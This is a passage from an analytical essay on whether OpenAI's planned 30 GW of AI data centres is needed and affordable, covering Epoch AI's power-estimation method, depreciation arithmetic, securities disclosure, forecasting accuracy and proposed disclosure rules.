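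Epoch AI began its tracker of the largest AI data centres with 13 American sites. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it works. Researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, looking for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation close together. They count the cooling units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove from a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas turn this into power:

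IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

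At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Backup generators pollute the air, so owners usually also need a permit that lists their number and size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

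Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish 9 GW from 3 GW, but not from 8 GW. The estimates can also be far off when researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells access to its rival model instead of publishing it.

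The method is of little use for plans more than two or three years ahead, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started. A photograph also can't show who rents the chips, or whether they are used to train a model or to answer ChatGPT users' questions.

### Can customers pay for it?

At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, 30 GW costs $1.23 trillion, somewhat less than Altman's $1.4 trillion. Let C be the total cost and s the share spent on chips and other computing equipment. If the equipment lasts m years and everything else lasts n years, the annual depreciation (the value lost as assets wear out or become obsolete) is

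C × (s/m + (1 − s)/n).

With two-thirds of the money spent on equipment that lasts five years, and the rest on buildings and power systems that last 20, this gives

$820 billion / 5 + $410 billion / 20 = $164 billion + $20.5 billion ≈ $185 billion a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Depreciation on the full 30 GW would be 3.7 times that. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

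| Assumption changed | Total cost | Depreciation a year | Multiple of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.23 trillion | $185 billion | 3.7 |
| Equipment lasts three years | $1.23 trillion | $294 billion | 5.9 |
| Equipment lasts eight years | $1.23 trillion | $123 billion | 2.5 |
| $30 billion per GW | $900 billion | $135 billion | 2.7 |
| $20 billion per GW | $600 billion | $90 billion | 1.8 |
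| 15 GW instead of 30 | $615 billion | $92 billion | 1.8 |

The $30 billion figure is Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt of total site power. The $20 billion figure is what Altman hopes the cost will be in the future, over a "five-year lifecycle of that equipment", according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. His phrase also supports the assumption that chips last five years.

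Depreciation is only part of the bill. The owners of the data centres also want a return. If they require 10 percent a year, the annual payment on an asset that costs K and lasts L years is

K × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^(−L)).

That comes to $216 billion for the equipment and $48 billion for the rest. Running 30 GW all year takes 263 terawatt-hours, which would cost $18 billion at an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour. The total is about $283 billion a year, excluding OpenAI's staff costs.

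Comparing that with today's revenue is a little unfair, since most of the 30 GW doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, against roughly $36 billion in 2026, according to Stan. At $350 billion, OpenAI could pay the $283 billion and have $67 billion left for everything else. But its revenue would have to grow by about 77 percent a year for four years, and in the autumn of 2026 it wasn't growing.

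OpenAI's 2025 results give some support to the builders' argument that revenue follows computing power. The company took in $13 billion that year while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. That is about $10.4 billion per gigawatt if capacity averaged 1.25 GW, slightly more than the full annual cost of $9.4 billion per gigawatt calculated above. So 30 GW could just about pay for itself if revenue per gigawatt stayed the same at 24 times the capacity. Competition and better chips make that doubtful, because both tend to lower the price of computation.

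OpenAI can't pay for 30 GW of capacity from its present revenue under any assumption in the table, but the revenue it forecasts for 2030 could cover depreciation in every case. The plan is therefore mainly a bet on selling AI services. If that revenue doesn't appear, investors would have to fund the capacity because they believe in AGI, and this arithmetic doesn't show that AGI needs that capacity.

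### What companies tell people who can sue them

Lehane wrote to the White House about a shortage of electricity and competition with China. OpenAI's list of risks for potential investors covered its dependence on Microsoft, possible disruption at the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, and about $665 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*. These accounts are compatible. A reader should look for the same quantity given two different values, or for a warning that only one audience received.

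In its 2025 paper for policymakers, Anthropic said it expected to use a 5 GW data centre for a single training run in 2028. It did not repeat that figure in its prospectus, where it told investors only that it needed "enormous and increasing quantities" of compute. Anthropic may no longer have believed the earlier number, or its lawyers may have seen no reason to include a forecast that could prove wrong.

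Filings are most useful for checking contracts. Kahn reports that by June 2026, Anthropic's customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver, and that the company was offering discounts to those who would accept fixed minimum payments. AIStockWire's newsletter article *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's own compute contracts as non-cancelable. That is about 41 times what its customers had signed for. An outsider can also compare successive versions of a filing. Between 26 October and 2 November, Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Rijo.

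OpenAI has published no such filing. It has put off going public until the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reports, so outsiders have to estimate its obligations from its suppliers' documents. AIStockWire found $730.4 billion of signed contracts for computing power, about half of Altman's $1.4 trillion. PitchBook (2026) put the obligations at more than $1.15 trillion. Most of the difference seems to come from deals with the chip companies Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which PitchBook includes. There is good reason to wait for the filing itself. An OpenAI executive told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet", according to Fortune.

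#### Exaggeration and the law

American securities law forbids misleading investors about anything important, even when a company's shares aren't publicly traded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this law, and in 2024 it brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims ("AI washing"), against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. The two firms paid a total of $400,000.

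The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC would find it much harder to challenge a claim that AGI requires massive infrastructure than it did to challenge Delphia's claim. Delphia described something it already had, which investigators could check, whereas a company that says AGI will need 30 GW is giving an opinion about the future. The law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with proper warnings, but it doesn't extend this protection to initial public offerings.

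In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an opinion in a share offering can illegally mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer would therefore take a serious legal risk by telling investors that AGI requires massive infrastructure if its own experiments suggested that much less was needed. The risk would be lower in a speech or a policy paper, so it is useful to compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells other audiences.

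Lawsuits sometimes reveal what companies said in private. Without Musk's case against OpenAI, the public would probably not have Sutskever's 2017 estimate that AGI could take less than $10 billion of hardware. But such documents can appear years late, and each side looks for those that help it win. Neither side in that case was trying to find out how much compute AGI needs. Utility regulators' hearings are quicker and often more relevant, since consumer advocates can usually send a utility written questions about its forecasts.

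### Who pays if the plan fails?

A company that has to pay when it overestimates its needs has a reason to ask only for what it expects to use. Under Ohio's tariff, requests for data centre power fell by more than half once developers had to pay for a study and sign contracts.

When Altman ruled out government guarantees for OpenAI's data centres in November 2025, he added that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad business decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren still asked him under what circumstances OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout, and said the company appeared to be "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public share its losses, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

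OpenAI has since promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Read literally, the promise excludes leased campuses, and OpenAI rents much of its capacity. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus, a third the size of the whole 2025 plan, from a SoftBank company, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). OpenAI also proposed industry rules to protect residents no matter which company builds nearby, which would cover leased campuses if the other companies accepted them.

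OpenAI's partners carry much of the remaining risk. The company expected to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, about $27 billion less than it had forecast in May, even though its planned spending on compute had risen. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. Oracle alone is due $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI's projected net revenue for that year, according to PitchBook. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle's shareholders and lenders will lose money, and so will OpenAI's investors, though they can't lose more than they put in.

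AIStockWire couldn't find out whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. If it can, OpenAI has only an option on that capacity, and the headline total overstates how sure the company is that it will need it. If it can't, OpenAI is taking a large risk on its own forecast. That would show that OpenAI believes the forecast, but not that the forecast is right, since the telecom companies that went bankrupt also believed theirs.

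### How often do such forecasts come true?

Planners usually estimate a project from its own details, such as the size of the site and the price of the parts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the inside view. It tends to produce optimistic estimates, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster instead collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and uses the distribution of those errors to correct the new forecast.

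Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, developed the method for large public works. With Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, he compared forecasts with results for hundreds of transport projects, in studies published in 2002 and 2005:

| Projects | Average cost compared with forecast | Average traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 45 percent higher | 51 percent lower |
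| Bridges and tunnels | 34 percent higher | Not reported separately |
| Roads | 20 percent higher | 9.5 percent higher |

The cost study covered 258 projects, of which almost nine in ten went over budget. British transport officials later used this kind of evidence to set standard corrections to cost estimates. A railway's promoters must add 40 percent to their estimate for an even chance of staying within the new figure, and 57 percent for a four in five chance.

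Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism, an honest mistake, from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate demand to get a project approved. He and his colleagues found that cost estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. Because honest forecasters should learn from experience, he concluded that many of the underestimates were deliberate. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters in the 1980s who said their superiors had pressed them to change their numbers. Critics of Flyvbjerg reply that many overruns happen because a project grows after the first estimate, which requires neither optimism nor lying.

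Better data can help an honest forecaster, but a dishonest one will ignore it unless a wrong forecast costs money. To tell the two apart, outsiders can look for errors that always favour the company, or for private forecasts that differ from public ones. OpenAI's figures of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July resemble such a pair, but they are weak evidence of anything deliberate because they are five months apart and may cover different categories.

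No one has a good reference class for 30 GW of AI data centres. Their construction costs may be fairly predictable, because builders make the same halls and racks many times. In Flyvbjerg's later data, solar farms, which also consist of identical parts, ran only about 1 percent over budget on average. Demand is harder to predict. If OpenAI's 2030 revenue fell as far short of its forecast as railway traffic did on average, it would be about $170 billion, less than the depreciation on 30 GW of data centres. Railways are a poor match for a software business, so this is only a stress test.

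OpenAI's own forecasts are closer to the subject:

| What OpenAI forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Computing capacity at the end of 2025 | 2.4 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT at the end of 2025 | 1 billion | Missed |
| Annualised revenue in November 2026 | About $62 billion | About $50 billion |

The capacity forecast comes from a person who spoke to The Information, and the user target from Estrada's *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (2026). The errors that can be measured are between 20 and 30 percent, and one of them is in OpenAI's favour. Four forecasts are too few to establish a bias. They were also made about a year ahead at most, while the plan for 30 GW extends eight years ahead.

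### Write the forecast down

People remember their forecasts as better than they were, so both sides should write theirs down with a probability, a date and a source that will settle the matter. For OpenAI's plan, useful ones would include:

| Forecast | Date | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has at least 9 GW in operation | End of March 2028 | Its published capacity, checked against Epoch AI |
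| An AI system completes research projects unaided at an agreed standard | End of March 2028 | Outside scientists, on unpublished problems |
| A developer with less than half of OpenAI's capacity passes the same test | One year after the first to pass | The same scientists, with published capacity |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $350 billion | 2030 | Audited accounts |

The third forecast bears most directly on necessity, and it is the one that neither side usually makes.

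The Brier score is a simple way to score such forecasts. It equals (p − x)², where p is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a builder gives the first forecast a 90 percent chance and a critic gives it 30 percent. If OpenAI has the 9 GW, the builder scores 0.01 and the critic 0.49. If it doesn't, the builder scores 0.81 and the critic 0.09. One result could be luck, so the average over many forecasts matters more. Always saying 50 percent gives an average of 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that over a long period deserves little attention.

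### What no outside test can settle

Developers have unpublished scaling results. OpenAI may have a curve like the one it used to predict GPT-4's error, but for a model that needs several gigawatts. If so, it has a basis for its confidence, but outsiders can't examine it, and they can't reliably tell a company that has such a curve from one that only hopes for it.

Even with perfect data, the claim would be hard to test because AGI is undefined. The March 2028 version is testable only because it replaces AGI with a narrower goal, and a company can always say it meant something else.

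Some claims also come true because people act on them. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example from 1948, a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If investors believe that only a company with many gigawatts of power can build AGI, they will fund such companies, and researchers with cheaper ideas will struggle to test them. The first AGI would then probably come from a huge data centre. The builders' forecasts would score very well, but nobody would know whether a smaller project could have built it.

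Chinese developers offer a partial way around this problem, because export controls limit their access to the best chips regardless of what their investors believe. Their progress shows what capable teams can do with limited access to those chips, but the test is imperfect because they can also learn from earlier American models.

### What companies could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be how much of a developer's computing power goes to final training runs, other research and customers, and how much stands idle. Developers object that rivals could use these figures to work out their plans. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Developers could instead publish rounded figures a year late, which would reveal much less to rivals but still let outsiders judge whether a request for more capacity was plausible.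 Confidential reporting is also possible, since the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to record their training compute and give the figure to regulators on request.

A company could also prove that it had a scaling forecast without revealing it until after the model's release. Before a training run, it would write down the results it expected at several levels of compute and publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that anyone can later use to confirm that the text hasn't changed. After releasing the model, it would publish the document. A dishonest company could prepare several forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one, so companies would have to number their forecasts and eventually publish them all. Developers might still object that even old forecasts help competitors plan.

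OpenAI and its suppliers could publish the cancellation terms of their contracts. They may object that this would weaken them in negotiations with other partners, but Anthropic disclosed such terms in its prospectus and still raised about $90 billion.

Developers could tell regulators about every site where they have requested electricity for the same project. They reasonably fear that landowners would raise their prices if the list became public, but a regulator could keep it confidential and publish only the total demand, counting each project once.

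Finally, a government could require any company that cites AGI when asking for public help to state its goal, the amount it needs, the date it expects to reach the goal, and what it would do with half that amount. Companies would object that an honest forecast could bring a lawsuit if it turned out wrong. This objection is reasonable, because a company that fears being sued will write something as vague as "enormous and increasing quantities". Congress could reduce that fear by protecting such forecasts from lawsuits as long as the company believed them and published its assumptions.
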